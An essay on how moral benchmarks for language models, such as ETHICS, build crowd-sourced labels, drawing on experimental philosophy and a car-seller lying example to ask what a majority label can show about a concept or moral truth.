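# Eliciting moral judgements from language models when ordinary concepts are unsettled

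## How moral benchmarks use human answers

A language model is a program that writes by predicting how a passage is likely to continue. The models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT now answer questions about what people ought to do, and researchers want to know how well they do it. Researchers usually measure this with a moral benchmark, which is a fixed set of test items with a rule for scoring the model's answers. Most of these benchmarks reward a model for giving the answer that people gave. Many of those people have no training in ethics and answer quickly. The scores are hard to interpret when ordinary usage does not settle whether a word like "lie", "harm" or "wrong" applies to a case.

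A benchmark item consists of a scenario, a question about it, and a stored answer, called the label. A metric turns the model's answers into a number, most simply the share that match the labels. In one invented item, a buyer asks a car seller whether the car has been in an accident. The seller replies, "I have never had an accident in it." That is true, but the seller knows that the previous owner had one. The question is, "Did the seller lie?" A benchmark builder might ask a hundred people, find that seventy say yes, and store "yes" as the label. A model that answers "no" then loses a point, but it is much less clear what this shows about the model.

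### How ETHICS was made

The standard early example of a moral benchmark is ETHICS, which Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues presented in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2020). Its five parts cover justice, duties, virtues, well-being and commonsense morality. In the commonsense part, the model reads a first-person story and decides whether the narrator did something clearly wrong.

Most of the scenarios came from crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online. The workers had to pass a qualification test before they could write items. According to Clausen, Kutuzov and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Moral Judgment by Large Language Models*, they were English speakers from North America and Great Britain. Five workers then relabelled each scenario, and the team kept it only if at least four agreed (the rules for the virtue and well-being parts differ). Longer stories came from a Reddit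 forum where people describe a personal conflict and readers vote on who was in the wrong. The team kept only stories with at least 100 votes and 95% agreement. It put about a thousand items on which people split into a separate set.

Filtering like this makes sense because crowd workers misread and click carelessly, and a mislabelled item lowers the scores of models that answer it correctly. A second opinion from five people is a cheap check. But the same rule also removes cases on which careful people disagree, and a vote count does not show whether a split came from carelessness or real disagreement.

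The rule also lets through many cases on which people are divided. In the car seller example, 70% of people say "lied". If workers answer independently, there is about a 53% chance that at least four out of five will say "lied" and the item will enter the benchmark, where its label will look as firm as the label on a story about theft. Even when the public is evenly divided, at least four of five workers will choose a given side about 19% of the time. The Reddit rule is far stricter, although Reddit voters can read one another's comments first, so their hundred answers are not independent.

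"Accuracy" means different things in different parts of ETHICS. On commonsense items, it is the share of stories on which the model matches the label. On well-being items, the model ranks two scenarios by how pleasant they are and is correct when its ranking matches the stored one. Items on justice, duties and virtues come in groups of related sentences, and the model gets credit only when it classifies the whole group correctly, so 60% there is harder to reach than 60% on commonsense stories. All these figures measure agreement with labels that a large majority of a small panel had already agreed on. A high score is decent evidence that a model has learned the easy judgements, but I think it is much weaker evidence about cases like the car seller's.

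The team also had annotators in India label items, and 93.9% of their answers matched the stored ones. This is evidence that the labels are not purely local. But the items had already been filtered for agreement, so the result provides little evidence about whether people in different countries agree on moral questions in general.

### How common the practice is

Comparison with a stored answer is now the normal method. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026), in *Beyond Verdicts*, surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluate the moral competence of language models. All but one asked for verdicts, meaning bare judgements such as "wrong" or "a lie", and 52 compared the model's judgements with some reference standard. Not all of the 52 relied on lay people, since some researchers took their standard from experts. Only 10 papers examined whether a verdict was reasonable, that is, within acceptable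 moral bounds whether or not it matched a reference answer. (Later in the paper Snoswell and colleagues call the testing of an acceptable range "still untouched", which is hard to square with the 10. Either way the number is small.)

Clausen and colleagues counted datasets instead of papers and found 45, of which 27 share material with one another and 18 stand alone. They trace most of the linked datasets to three sources: ETHICS, Scruples and Social-Chem-101. A weakness in any of these sources therefore tends to reappear in the datasets that draw on it. ETHICS items, for example, went into MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, and from there into its translations. Scruples took stories and votes from Reddit and added crowd workers' judgements on pairs of actions. For Social-Chem-101, crowd workers read everyday situations, many of them from Reddit, and wrote rules of thumb about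 them.

Other teams have also copied the practice of dropping items on which people disagree. *JETHICS* (2025), a Japanese dataset with the same categories as ETHICS, leaves out examples that received divided evaluations.

### Four things a label can stand for

In their abstract, Hendrycks and colleagues describe ETHICS both as a measure of a model's knowledge of basic moral concepts and as a test of whether the model can predict widespread moral judgements. A model can do well on one and badly on the other. This looseness is typical of the field. In *Values, Ethics, Morals?*, Vida, Simon and Lauscher (2023) reviewed 92 papers on morality in language technology and found that 61 did not define their terms. They also list eleven works, including ETHICS, whose models make moral judgements about new cases although the data only describe what people think.

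Go back to the car seller, with "lied" as the label and a model that says "no".

If the label reports what people say, a model that disagrees with it has only made a wrong forecast, whether or not the seventy were right. This is the most modest way to read a label and the easiest to defend, provided that the builder says which people it describes. For example, Clausen and colleagues note that the moral items in the translated versions of MMLU cover only the moral standards of the United States in 2020. A question framed like that has an answer even if those standards are mistaken.

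Suppose instead that the label stands for what a shared concept covers. The seventy people's answers are then evidence of what the word "lie" means. The mismatch may arise because the model uses the word differently from ordinary speakers, or because many of the seventy misapplied their own word. Philosophers who define lying mostly want to capture the ordinary concept, as Wiegmann, Willemsen and Meibauer (2022) point out in *Lying, Deceptive Implicatures, and Commitment*. Most of them accept a definition that requires a speaker to assert something he believes to be false. The seller made no such assertion, so by that definition the model is right and the label is wrong.

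Wiegmann and colleagues doubt that the definition fits the ordinary concept. They gave 400 people fourteen short stories in which a speaker implies something he believes to be false, and the participants judged the speaker to be lying in ten. The earlier, smaller studies they review disagree. Weissman and Terkourafi (2018) showed 20 people fifteen such cases, and the average rating fell on the "not a lie" side of the scale for eleven of them. In two other studies, with about 30 people each, participants leaned towards "lie", though in one of them plain falsehoods were clearer cases of lying. On this evidence, many people do call some true but misleading answers lies, and the result depends heavily on the story. Whether any survey can show what a concept covers is also disputed.

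A label may also stand for what is morally right. Suppose an item asks whether the seller acted wrongly, rather than whether he lied, and most people say yes but the model says no. Either the model or the majority has made a moral mistake, and we can tell which from the label only if the majority is a reliable judge of morality. Some researchers read labels this way. *Exploring Multilingual Concepts of Human Value in Large Language Models* (2024) describes commonsense morality as concerned with moral correctness rather than with the beliefs found in a society. Clausen and colleagues object that this treats a fact about opinion as a moral finding, so they prefer "agreement" to "accuracy". Their objection is weaker when the case is extreme, such as cruelty for fun, and agreement is overwhelming. Snoswell and colleagues also make an exception for extreme cases, though they otherwise reject the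 idea of a moral answer key.

Finally, a label may stand for what a public would accept. Snoswell and colleagues start from the political philosopher John Rawls's observation that reasonable people disagree about many moral questions, and they want a model's verdicts to stay within an acceptable range. "No, he didn't lie, though he misled the buyer" probably falls within it, since thirty people in the example and most philosophers of lying would agree that he didn't lie. The mismatch would then not count against the model. "The buyer has no grounds for complaint" might fall outside the range. But answers to "Did he lie?" are not enough to determine which verdicts are acceptable. The builder would have to ask people which answers they could accept from an adviser, and decide whether "acceptable" means what a public in fact tolerates or, as Snoswell and colleagues intend, what is reasonable.

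### Why "lie" may not settle the case

The thirty people who said "no" may have been careless, or they may have been using English competently. Usage is unsettled when the way a community uses a word does not determine whether the word applies to a case.

The simplest source of the split is ambiguity, where a word has two or more established senses. *Truth and Deception* (2026), an economic study of communication, cites two definitions of "lie" from the Merriam-Webster dictionary. One requires an untrue statement made with intent to deceive, while the other requires only that someone create a false or misleading impression. The seller lied only in the second, broader sense. Each sense is an admissible reading, meaning a way of making the word precise that fits its settled uses. If ambiguity fully explains the split, the seventy and the thirty do not disagree about the seller. However, a dictionary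 entry is weak evidence of ambiguity, because lexicographers also divide what may be a single loose sense into separate definitions.

A vague word, such as "bald" or "tall", applies by degree, with clear cases at either end and no sharp boundary between them. Replies to the buyer could run from "It has never been in an accident" through "I have never had an accident in it" to "It drives beautifully." Each is a little less of an answer than the one before, and it would be odd to insist on an exact point where lying stops. Wiegmann and colleagues propose a factor that could vary along such a series, the speaker's degree of commitment to what he implies. In their experiment, judgements of lying closely tracked judgements of commitment.

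The car seller resembles the speakers in two of the cases they discuss. In one, Rebecca asks Dennis whether he is going to a party, and Dennis, who is going, says, "I have to work." His reply makes no sense unless it means no, so he seems committed to "no". In the other, which they take from the philosopher Jennifer Saul, a dying woman asks a doctor about her son. The doctor says that he saw him yesterday and he was fine, though he knows that the son has since been killed. That reply would make sense from an honest doctor who had heard nothing since yesterday. The seller resembles the doctor because an honest owner who knew nothing of the car's earlier history could say the same words. He also resembles Dennis, because he is answering a yes-or-no question and a buyer would normally take his reply as a no. The commitment account therefore puts him somewhere between the two, where one would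 expect it to be unclear whether a vague word applies.

In the 1940s, the philosopher Friedrich Waismann used the term "open texture" for the possibility that even a word with no present borderline cases may not clearly apply or fail to apply in a situation nobody foresaw. His example was a substance that passes every known chemical test for gold but emits a new kind of radiation. Speakers have never decided whether to call it gold, because the question has never come up. In the car example, suppose the seller leaves a box blank on a website and an automatic system writes "no accidents" in the advertisement. The sentence is false and the buyer believes it, but no person asserted it. If no rule yet determines whether this is a lie, asking more people what "lie" means will not uncover one.

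In 1956 the philosopher W. B. Gallie described what he called essentially contested concepts, such as art, democracy and social justice. Words for these concepts express approval or disapproval, and the things they describe have many parts. Rival groups weigh the parts differently, and each claims to use the word correctly. "Lie" is probably a poor example, and "honest dealing" a better one. One person thinks an honest seller volunteers the defects he knows about. Another thinks an honest seller need only answer the buyer's questions, since the buyer can ask more. Their disagreement over the word is partly about how people should trade, and neither will give in on learning that more people side with the other.

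### "Lie" and "wrong"

Judging whether a morally loaded word such as "lie" applies is different from reaching an overall moral verdict. Someone can say without contradiction that a seller did not lie but still treated the buyer badly, or that a man who misdirected a would-be murderer lied and did the right thing. The law sometimes makes a similar distinction. *Truth and Deception* reports that perjury statutes can depend on literal falsehood, whether or not anyone was deceived, while other laws cover statements that mislead by omission.

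Researchers have a separate word, paltering, for deceiving people with true statements, as the seller did. *When intents to educate can misinform* lists marketing and sales among the places where paltering is common. A model that answered "he paltered, and he shouldn't have" would have described the case precisely, but a scorer looking for "lied" would mark the answer wrong.

People's answers can also mix the two judgements. Wiegmann and Willemsen (2017), in *How the truth can make a great lie*, used several stories about a car salesman called Nick. In one, Nick reassures a customer about the size of the boot by citing his wife, his boss and his first love, who are all the same woman. Of 101 participants, 81 agreed that he lied. In another, someone has turned back the milometer, and Nick answers a question about its accuracy by praising how precisely it measures distance. Of 103 participants,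 80 agreed that he lied. But participants could only agree or disagree with the statement that Nick lied. Wiegmann and Willemsen suggest that some people may have agreed in order to condemn him, without believing that "lied" was the right word, and they varied the number of questions in a later experiment to check this.

If that happens in a benchmark, the label "lied" partly reflects a judgement that the speaker did wrong. A commonsense item in the style of ETHICS asks only whether the narrator did something clearly wrong, so the answers give no evidence about what respondents count as a lie. In *Is lying morally different from misleading?*, Wiegmann uses the case of Dennis to ask whether a plain falsehood is morally worse than a misleading truth that produces the same false belief. To put that question to people or to a model, a benchmark builder has to first ask separately whether the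 speaker lied and whether he did wrong.

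## Whether a survey can show what a moral concept means

Suppose a benchmark builder asks people separately whether the car seller lied and whether he did wrong, and seventy out of a hundred still say he lied. Kauppinen (2007), in *The Rise and Fall of Experimental Philosophy*, argues that such a result would not show that "lie", as English speakers use the word, covers what the seller did, and that a bigger survey would not help. Kauppinen was criticising philosophers who run surveys, but crowd-labelled benchmarks rely on the same kind of evidence.

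### Two readings of "we would say"

Conceptual analysis tries to state when a concept applies. Philosophers test their statements against judgements about cases, which they usually report in the first person plural, as in "We would not say that she knows." The plural matters because the concepts are public. Someone who wonders whether she is morally responsible for an accident wants to know whether she is responsible in the ordinary sense, and a philosopher who has invented a private sense cannot answer her question. So a judgement can support an analysis only if people with no stake in the theory would share it.

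Experimental philosophers use surveys to check claims of the form "In situation S, we would say that X is C." According to Kauppinen, they treat such a claim as a prediction that most non-specialists will say that X is C if presented with S. A researcher can test this prediction by describing S in a short story, giving the story to a representative sample and counting the answers.

Kauppinen thinks that philosophers are making a different claim. He reads the sentence as a hypothesis about what people would say if

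- they were competent users of the concept,
- they considered the case in sufficiently ideal conditions, and
- only considerations of meaning influenced their answer.

For short, these are the competence, care and meaning conditions. He says philosophers leave them unstated, much as a New Yorker can say "I love the City" without naming it. He calls answers that meet all three conditions robust intuitions, and the answers people give to a survey, whatever produced them, surface intuitions. The seventy votes for "lied" are surface intuitions. A builder who wants her label to stand for what the concept covers needs to know how the same people would answer if they met all three conditions.

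### The psychopath and the chairman

Kauppinen discusses two studies at length. One concerns moral internalism, the view that a person who sincerely judges an act to be wrong must be at least somewhat motivated to avoid it. He gives his own example of George, who keeps saying that everyone has a duty to make sacrifices in wartime and knows that a war is on, but isn't motivated to make any himself. Internalists claim that we would not call George's judgement sincere, and they take this to reflect the concept of a moral judgement.

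Shaun Nichols (2002) told undergraduates without philosophical training about John, a psychopath who has killed people for their money. John says he knows that hurting others is wrong but doesn't care. Nichols asked whether John really understands that hurting others is morally wrong, and nearly 85% said yes. He concluded that internalists have the ordinary concept wrong.

Kauppinen remarks in a note that the question does not quite match the thesis. Internalism is about people who both understand what a moral commitment is and make one. Someone could think that John understands that hurting people is wrong but deny that he has made the judgement himself. His understanding would be roughly like that of someone who knows the rules of a game but refuses to play. Benchmark items can have the same problem when a question's wording does not match the concept the builder has in mind.

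In the other study, by Joshua Knobe (2003), a vice-president tells the chairman of a company that a new programme will raise profits and harm the environment. The chairman says that he doesn't care at all about the environment and only wants profit. He starts the programme, and it harms the environment. Knobe put this story to people in Central Park, and 82% said that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally. When Knobe changed "harm" to "help" and left the rest of the story alone, 77% of respondents said that the chairman did *not* help the environment intentionally.

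The chairman's state of mind seems to be the same in both stories, so if "intentionally" describes only a state of mind, people should answer both questions alike. Knobe concluded that moral considerations play a part in the ordinary concept of intentional action. A builder who stored the majority answers as labels would be relying on that conclusion or something like it, since a model that treated the two stories alike would be marked wrong on one of them.

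### Why Kauppinen wants each condition

Nobody would test a theory of knowledge on a small child's judgements. Adults also differ in competence, and one person's competence can vary from concept to concept. Someone who believes that knowing is just feeling certain may use "know" correctly in conversation but will misjudge harder cases.

It is hard to say which speakers are competent. Competent speakers mostly apply a word correctly, so identifying them requires some idea of what counts as correct, and Kauppinen argues that we cannot get this just by watching what people do. He borrows an example from the philosopher Saul Kripke. Some people forget to carry when they add, so they might answer 115 when asked for 57 + 68. Such a person still means addition by "plus", even though her answers do not fit it, because she would correct the sum if someone pointed out the missing carry. She would not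 reply that she had made no mistake because she meant some other operation, one that gives 115.

Kauppinen then applies the point to whole communities. If everyone tends to forget to carry in the same kind of sum, the majority answer is wrong by the majority's own rule. This part of the objection matters most for benchmarks, because no amount of agreement among workers rules out a shared mistake.

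The care condition is easier to accept. Competent people make mistakes when they are hurried, bored or upset, and they recognise this. For example, we distrust colour judgements we made in odd lighting, and we sometimes withdraw blame once we have calmed down. Strange cases take more thought than familiar ones, and a speaker may need to compare several before she notices that her answer to one conflicts with her answers to the others. Kauppinen says that a hasty answer, or one that does not fit a person's other uses of the word, is not her robust intuition.

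The meaning condition is needed because people avoid some sentences for reasons other than their being false. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Gilbert Ryle observed that we ask whether an action was voluntary only when it seems to have been someone's fault. He concluded that "voluntary" properly applies only to things that people ought not to have done. But "I voluntarily had lunch yesterday" is true, even though it sounds odd. It sounds odd because listeners expect speakers to give about as much information as a conversation needs, so they wonder what was unusual about the lunch. On Kauppinen's account, Ryle mistook what we would say for what the word means, even though he was a competent and careful speaker.

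Fred Adams and Annie Steadman (2004) explained Knobe's result along similar lines. They argued that saying the chairman did not harm the environment intentionally would suggest he is not to blame, so people who want to blame him say he harmed it intentionally. Wiegmann and Willemsen had the same worry about the answers to their car salesman stories.

### Whether a better survey could check the conditions

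Kauppinen thinks that existing surveys failed to check these conditions, and he doubts that any detached survey could. For competence, Weinberg, Nichols and Stich (2001) used a control question to exclude respondents who equated knowledge with feeling certain. Kauppinen approves of this but points out that the researchers first had to decide that feeling certain was not the relevant sense of "know". A survey cannot justify that decision, because the decision determines whose answers the survey counts.

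To check whether a respondent answered carefully, a researcher would have to find out whether the respondent made a mistake by her own standards. That means going back over her answers with her, asking for reasons and raising similar cases. This is a conversation, which is the method Kauppinen recommends.

He is less strict about meaning, where he calls the problems practical rather than problems of principle. In a note he suggests asking people whether it is contradictory to say that the chairman did not harm the environment intentionally but is still to blame. If they see no contradiction and still call the harm intentional, their answer is less likely to come from a wish to blame the chairman. A builder could run the same test with "He didn't lie, but he is to blame for misleading the buyer."

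### The argument from disagreement

Kauppinen also has an argument that does not depend on the three conditions. In Nichols's survey, about 85% of people said the psychopath understands that hurting others is wrong, and about 15% said he does not. A person's answer either reveals whether the case falls under her concept or does not.

Suppose it does not. Then the survey is no use for finding out about the concept.

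Suppose a survey can show what a moral concept means. If most respondents say that a psychopath "understands" and the rest say he doesn't, then only the majority's concept covers him. Kauppinen counts two people as sharing a concept only if it contributes in the same way to the truth conditions of what they say, that is, to what would have to be the case for their sentences to be true. By this standard the two groups have different concepts, so both can be right and they are merely talking past each other. Kauppinen finds this absurd. He says we know that in most such cases people really do disagree, so they must share a concept, and some of them must have misapplied it.

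When survey respondents disagree about whether a moral concept applies to a case, the split alone doesn't show that the minority misapplied the concept, as an experimental philosopher might claim. The minority may have read the case more carefully. Kauppinen asks what entitles a researcher to treat the majority's answers as evidence about everyone's concept and discount the minority's entirely.

A response can be evidence about a concept without settling what the concept covers. Suppose that a hundred people share one concept of lying and that each of them, independently, has a 60% chance of applying it correctly to the car seller. The majority will then be right about 97% of the time, which is a good reason to side with it. But if the story misleads people, so that each has only a 40% chance of being right, the majority will be wrong about 97% of the time, and a larger sample will make a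 wrong majority even more likely.

The builder cannot tell from the vote count which of these situations she is in. She needs some other reason to think that people usually judge cases of this kind correctly. For plain lies, she can use the reason Kauppinen gives when he defends philosophers' reliance on their own judgement: speakers have used the word for years, and other people have corrected them when they misused it. Speakers have had much less correction on replies like the seller's, and the people correcting them would also have disagreed with each other. So Kauppinen overstates the case when he says that we learn nothing from a split survey, but he is right that a survey's results cannot show that the survey is reliable.

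In *Experimental Philosophy*, an encyclopedia article sympathetic to the movement, Sytsma, Reuter and Willemsen (2026) note that most surveys ask people whether a word applies in a particular context. They acknowledge that drawing a conclusion about a concept from those answers seems to require a further inference.

### What quality checks do for a benchmark item

Benchmark builders take some care over the answers they collect, as ETHICS did with a qualification test and relabelling. *The Past and Future of Experimental Philosophy*, Nadelhoffer and Nahmias's reply to Kauppinen in the same journal issue, describes how philosophers run surveys. Researchers ask respondents to read carefully and give them plenty of time. They exclude people who fail questions about the story, shuffle the order of cases and often ask respondents to explain their answers afterwards. A builder who used all these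 methods for "Did the seller lie?" would catch many errors but still miss some of the ones that worry Kauppinen.

| Check | What it catches | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Qualification test | People who cannot follow the task or plainly misuse the word | Whether their grasp of "lie" extends to hard cases, unless the builder has already decided those cases |
| Question about the facts of the story | People who did not read it | Whether they thought about how the word applies |
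| Several workers per item, with a threshold for agreement | Stray clicks | Mistakes that most workers share |
| Random order of items | Bias from one fixed order | Whether an answer would survive comparison with other cases |
| Request for an explanation | Misreadings, and sometimes a wish to condemn | Influences that people do not notice in themselves |

These checks help most with the care condition, though they mainly test attention, which is only part of care. They help somewhat with competence by screening out clearly unqualified people. Apart from the request for an explanation, they help little with the meaning condition. The agreement threshold can even undermine it. If a story makes most readers angry with the speaker, and they say "lied" to express that anger, agreement rises and the item is more likely to pass.

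Nadelhoffer and Nahmias rely heavily on the statistical point that errors tend to cancel out when respondents are confused or mischievous in various ways. A clear result would therefore be unlikely unless most of them had "messed up" in the same direction. This is true, and it answers the complaint that some people click carelessly. But Kauppinen's examples involve errors in the same direction, as when people who forget to carry all get sums that are too low.

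A later study shows how this can happen. Nichols and Knobe (2007) described a universe in which earlier events completely determine everything. They asked one group whether a person in that universe could be fully morally responsible for his actions, and 86% said no. They told another group about a particular man there who burns down his house to kill his wife and children, and asked whether he was fully morally responsible. Only 28% said no. If this man is fully responsible, then someone in that universe can be, so the two majorities contradict each other. Unless the groups understood "responsible" differently, at least one majority was wrong. The study had only 41 participants, but the gap is very large.

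This result partly supports both sides. It bears out Kauppinen's warning that a clear majority can be mistaken, but it took an experiment to reveal the conflict, and a philosopher who had considered only the abstract question might never have noticed it.

### The reply from experimental philosophers

Nadelhoffer and Nahmias complain that Kauppinen treats experimental philosophy as a single project, whereas they distinguish three. In what they call experimental analysis, researchers find out which judgements ordinary people make and use them to support or challenge philosophical theories. Experimental descriptivists study the psychological processes behind the judgements. Experimental restrictionists collect evidence that judgements vary with things like culture or question order, and argue that philosophers should rely on them less.

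Kauppinen's objection applies mainly to experimental analysis. A descriptivist wants to know why people say what they say, so surface intuitions are good data for her. Likewise, a benchmark builder can ignore the objection if her labels only record what most people say, but if they are supposed to show what "lie" covers, she is doing experimental analysis and has to answer it.

Nadelhoffer and Nahmias also attack Kauppinen's alternative, which is that philosophers can mostly rely on their own reflection because they have spent their lives using the words in question. Philosophers are a small group with similar educations, and they tend to report intuitions that favour their own theories. People in general look for evidence that confirms what they already believe and overestimate how many others agree with them. Nadelhoffer and Nahmias say that whether philosophers are worse than anyone else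 in this respect is an empirical question, and that philosophers have mostly not checked.

Philosophers' claims about what ordinary people would say can turn out to be wrong when someone checks them. Christopher Hill considered an injured soldier who might have a severe pain that he does not feel, and reported that everyone he asked dismissed the idea as absurd. Reuter and Sytsma (2020) gave 57 people a short story about soldiers who notice no pain until the battle is over. As Sytsma and colleagues report, 70.2% preferred the description on which the soldier has a pain during the battle but does not feel it. Kauppinen could fairly object that these are only surface intuitions, but so were the answers Hill collected, and he had fewer safeguards. A benchmark builder who writes the labels herself because she distrusts crowds faces the same problem.

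Nadelhoffer and Nahmias then take Kauppinen's conditions in turn. On competence, they suggest that researchers "go conditional". Someone with a theory of what it takes to understand a concept can state the requirement, test who meets it and report what those people say. Others can argue about whether the requirement was a good one. For the car seller, a builder might report how many people say "lied" among those who agree that someone can deceive without lying. The requirement does not come from the survey, as Kauppinen would object, but researchers in other fields also take part of a theory for granted when they test predictions. The builder should state the requirement alongside the label, since a different requirement might change the label.

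Their best evidence concerns the meaning condition. The philosopher Alfred Mele suspected that Knobe's respondents called the harm intentional because they assumed that people are to blame only for what they do intentionally. He predicted that they would change their answers if reminded of cases of negligence. Knobe and Nadelhoffer each tested this by first giving people stories about drunk drivers. Nearly everyone said that the driver was to blame for the deaths but had not caused them intentionally. The same people then read stories like the chairman's and answered much as earlier respondents had, so the assumption probably does not explain Knobe's result. These studies also contradict Kauppinen's remark that separating meaning from other influences is "practically impossible" in surveys of amateurs, or at least show that researchers can rule out one influence at a time.

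Not all of the explanations of Knobe's result have been ruled out. Sytsma and colleagues sort the current explanations of it, and of similar results for causation, into three families. The concept itself may have a moral component. Something may distort people's answers, such as a desire to blame or how the question is asked. Or moral considerations may first affect some other judgement, for example about which alternatives are worth considering, and that judgement may then affect the answer.

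One experiment on causation makes the desire to blame look less important. Hitchcock and Knobe (2009) described a machine that short-circuits when a black wire and a red wire both touch the battery. The black wire is supposed to touch it and the red wire is not, but one day both do. On a scale from 1 to 7, people gave an average of 4.9 to the statement that the red wire's contact caused the short circuit and 2.7 to the same statement about the black wire. They are unlikely to have wanted to blame a wire. Still, other researchers suspect that effects of this kind come from the experimental materials, and there is no agreed explanation. A builder who treats the majority answer on such an item as the meaning of "caused" would be taking a side in an open dispute.

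Nadelhoffer and Nahmias have two replies to the argument from disagreement. First, researchers sometimes count majorities because a philosopher has made a claim about majorities. Galen Strawson, for example, wrote that almost all human beings believe they are free in a very strong sense, and a survey is a reasonable way to test that. Second, some splits may reflect two concepts. Nichols and Ulatowski asked people to explain their answers to Knobe's stories, and the explanations suggested that some people use "intentionally" to talk about a person's motive and others about what the person foresaw. If so, the conclusion that Kauppinen calls absurd is sometimes true.

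### Disagreeing without sharing a meaning

Kauppinen infers from people's disagreement that they share a concept. Plunkett and Sundell (2013) reject this kind of inference in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*. Their opening example comes from the philosopher R. M. Hare, who imagined a missionary arriving on an island of cannibals, a stereotype they distance themselves from. The missionary and the islanders both use "good" as a general term of praise, but the missionary applies it to meek and gentle people and the islanders apply it to people who collect many scalps. The two sides clearly disagree, and Hare concluded from this that they must mean the same thing by "good".

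Plunkett and Sundell reply that people can also disagree about how to use a word, and often express that disagreement just by using the word. They call such a dispute a metalinguistic negotiation. Suppose the buyer says, "You lied to me," and the seller says, "No, everything I said was true." They might agree about the accident, what was said and the seller's intentions. The buyer uses "lie" for any deliberate deception and the seller uses it only for false statements, so what each of them says may be true in his own sense of the word. But they still disagree about which use should prevail, and this matters to both of them because people treat liars differently from people who merely chose their words carefully.

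If this is possible, Kauppinen's argument has a gap, because the seventy and the thirty could mean different things by "lie" and still disagree. He could reply that most disputes are not like this, but he would then need to show that this particular dispute isn't, and the fact that people disagree is not enough to show that. Plunkett and Sundell point out in *Varieties of Metalinguistic Negotiation* that one can block the step from disagreement to shared meaning without proving that their analysis is true.

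In *What Metalinguistic Negotiations Can't Do*, Marques argues that such negotiations are neither necessary nor sufficient for genuine disputes about values. This limits how much they can explain, but Kauppinen's inference still fails if even some genuine disputes lack a shared meaning.

The buyer and the seller are arguing with each other, whereas survey respondents answer alone and usually never learn what the others said, so it is a stretch to call their disagreement a negotiation. Some respondents may have a view about how people ought to use "lie", while others have just picked up different habits, but their answers look the same. In either case, a builder who stores "lied" because seventy people chose it has adopted the majority's use of the word.

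### Verdicts of "wrong"

So far the question has been whether a word like "lie" applies, but many benchmark items ask whether somebody did something wrong. This is not normally a question about a concept. Two people can mean the same thing by "wrong" and still disagree about whether it is wrong to eat meat. The meaning of the word alone would usually not give them an answer. They also need facts about animals and some view about what we owe them.

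Most verdicts of "wrong" therefore should not have to meet the meaning condition. The other two conditions still matter, because someone who reads "wrong" as "illegal" or "unwise" has answered a different question, and a hurried moral judgement is as suspect as a hurried judgement about lying. Part of Kauppinen's worry about suggestion also still applies, since a respondent who thinks the narrator was within his rights may avoid "not wrong" so as not to seem to approve of what he did.

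In *X-Phi without Intuitions?*, Cappelen gives a different reason to doubt that a survey can do this. He denies that philosophers' judgements about cases are spontaneous or rest only on a grasp of concepts. One of his examples is a story by the epistemologist Stewart Cohen, in which Smith reads his itinerary at an airport and says he knows that the flight stops in Chicago. Mary and John, who have an important meeting there, worry about misprints, agree that Smith does not really know, and decide to ask the airline. Cohen sets out several possible answers, gives reasons for and against them, and comes to a tentative conclusion. Cappelen thinks that philosophers typically work like this, and that surveys which ignore their reasons cannot show whether the philosophers are right.

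This description fits moral verdicts well, whether or not it fits philosophy. Whether the car seller did wrong may depend on how serious the accident was and whether the buyer could easily have found out about it. Two people may both tick "wrong" for quite different reasons, and one of them may have assumed that the car was dangerous, but their answers won't show any of this.

The ticks can still show what a group of people believes about the seller, and Kauppinen says his argument does not challenge experimental psychology. If the builder wants a morally correct label, the arithmetic about majorities applies again, but it is harder to use because we usually have no independent way to find out how often people are right about morality.

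### If ideal speakers would still disagree

Kauppinen expects robust intuitions to mostly agree, at least in central cases, because people could hardly communicate otherwise. As evidence, he describes how the two sides of the debate over internalism have moved closer together. Most internalists now accept that depressed or weak-willed people can judge that they ought to do something without feeling motivated to do it. Their opponents accept that we doubt the sincerity of someone who professes a moral code but shows no inclination to follow it. This is some evidence that discussion helps, although it occurred among professional philosophers who had read one another's work.

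He also allows that convergence may fail in three ways. Two groups could keep giving different answers however carefully they thought, in which case they have different concepts. A concept could be so vague that there is no fact about which side follows the rule better. Or the word could depend subtly on context, so that each side is right about the context it has in mind. Nadelhoffer and Nahmias add that people may agree on a concept's clear examples but disagree about its boundaries.

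They also report the restrictionists' worry about differences between cultures. If people in two cultures consistently give different answers, a researcher who declares one group incompetent has probably assumed what she set out to show. Machery and colleagues (2004) told American and Hong Kong students a story in which the man everyone knows as Gödel stole his famous theorem from someone called Schmidt. They asked whom a speaker is talking about when he uses the name "Gödel" and knows only that Gödel proved the theorem. Of the Western participants, 56.5% chose the man who stole it, compared with 31.5% of the East Asian participants. Exact replications have had mixed results, according to Sytsma and colleagues, but the difference reappeared when researchers made the question clearer. It would be strange to say that either group does not know how to use names.

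A seventy-to-thirty vote on whether the car seller lied is compatible with three possibilities. If ideal speakers would all say "lied", that is the right label, even if most actual respondents say otherwise. If they would settle into two groups, one using "lie" for any deliberate deception and the other only for false statements, each admissible reading needs its own label. If "lie" is vague here, neither "yes" nor "no" is correct, and the best answer a model can give is that the case is borderline.

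More careful respondents would help to tell them apart, but they cannot settle a question that the word's meaning leaves open. If the word is vague and a builder keeps replacing respondents until her panel agrees about the seller, she has only found people who happen to draw the line in the same place.

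## Choosing whose answers count

A builder should choose her respondents before seeing any of their answers and base the choice on what she wants the label to represent.

If she wants to predict opinion, she needs a representative sample of a population she can name, such as adults in Britain. It doesn't matter how wise the respondents are. Making a sample larger doesn't make it representative. Imagine that 60% of people under forty say the car seller lied, and 80% of older people do. If 45% of adults are under forty, then 71% of all adults say the seller lied. A crowd panel in which four-fifths are under forty will give about 64%, however large it is. A skew towards the young is realistic, since Clausen and colleagues describe crowd workers as often young, liberal and North American.

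If the label should show what "lie" covers, she needs people who use the word competently, and their exact proportions matter less. Twenty might be enough if usage is uniform. She would still want them from different regions and generations, because a narrow group can share a habit that other speakers lack.

If a label stands for what a public would accept, she should ask the people the standard would affect. In the car seller case, those are buyers and dealers. A national sample of a thousand might contain only a handful of dealers, so she would have to recruit them separately. Dealers also gain from a lenient standard, so she has reason to report their answers separately from the buyers'.

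The remaining labels are for what is morally right. They should come from people with some claim to moral insight, but there is no agreement on who has it.

Builders often ask lay people for labels, whatever the purpose. Clausen and colleagues think lay labels are well suited to comparing models with people and to measuring how far people agree. They think these labels are unsuitable for checking whether a model applies a moral theory correctly, and would use scholars' labels instead.

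### The case for lay respondents

What an ordinary word means depends on how ordinary speakers use it. People defer to chemists about what counts as an acid, but hardly anyone defers to philosophers about what counts as a lie. A model's users are also mostly lay people, so if a model tells the car buyer that the seller "did not lie", she will understand "lie" as she and her friends use it.

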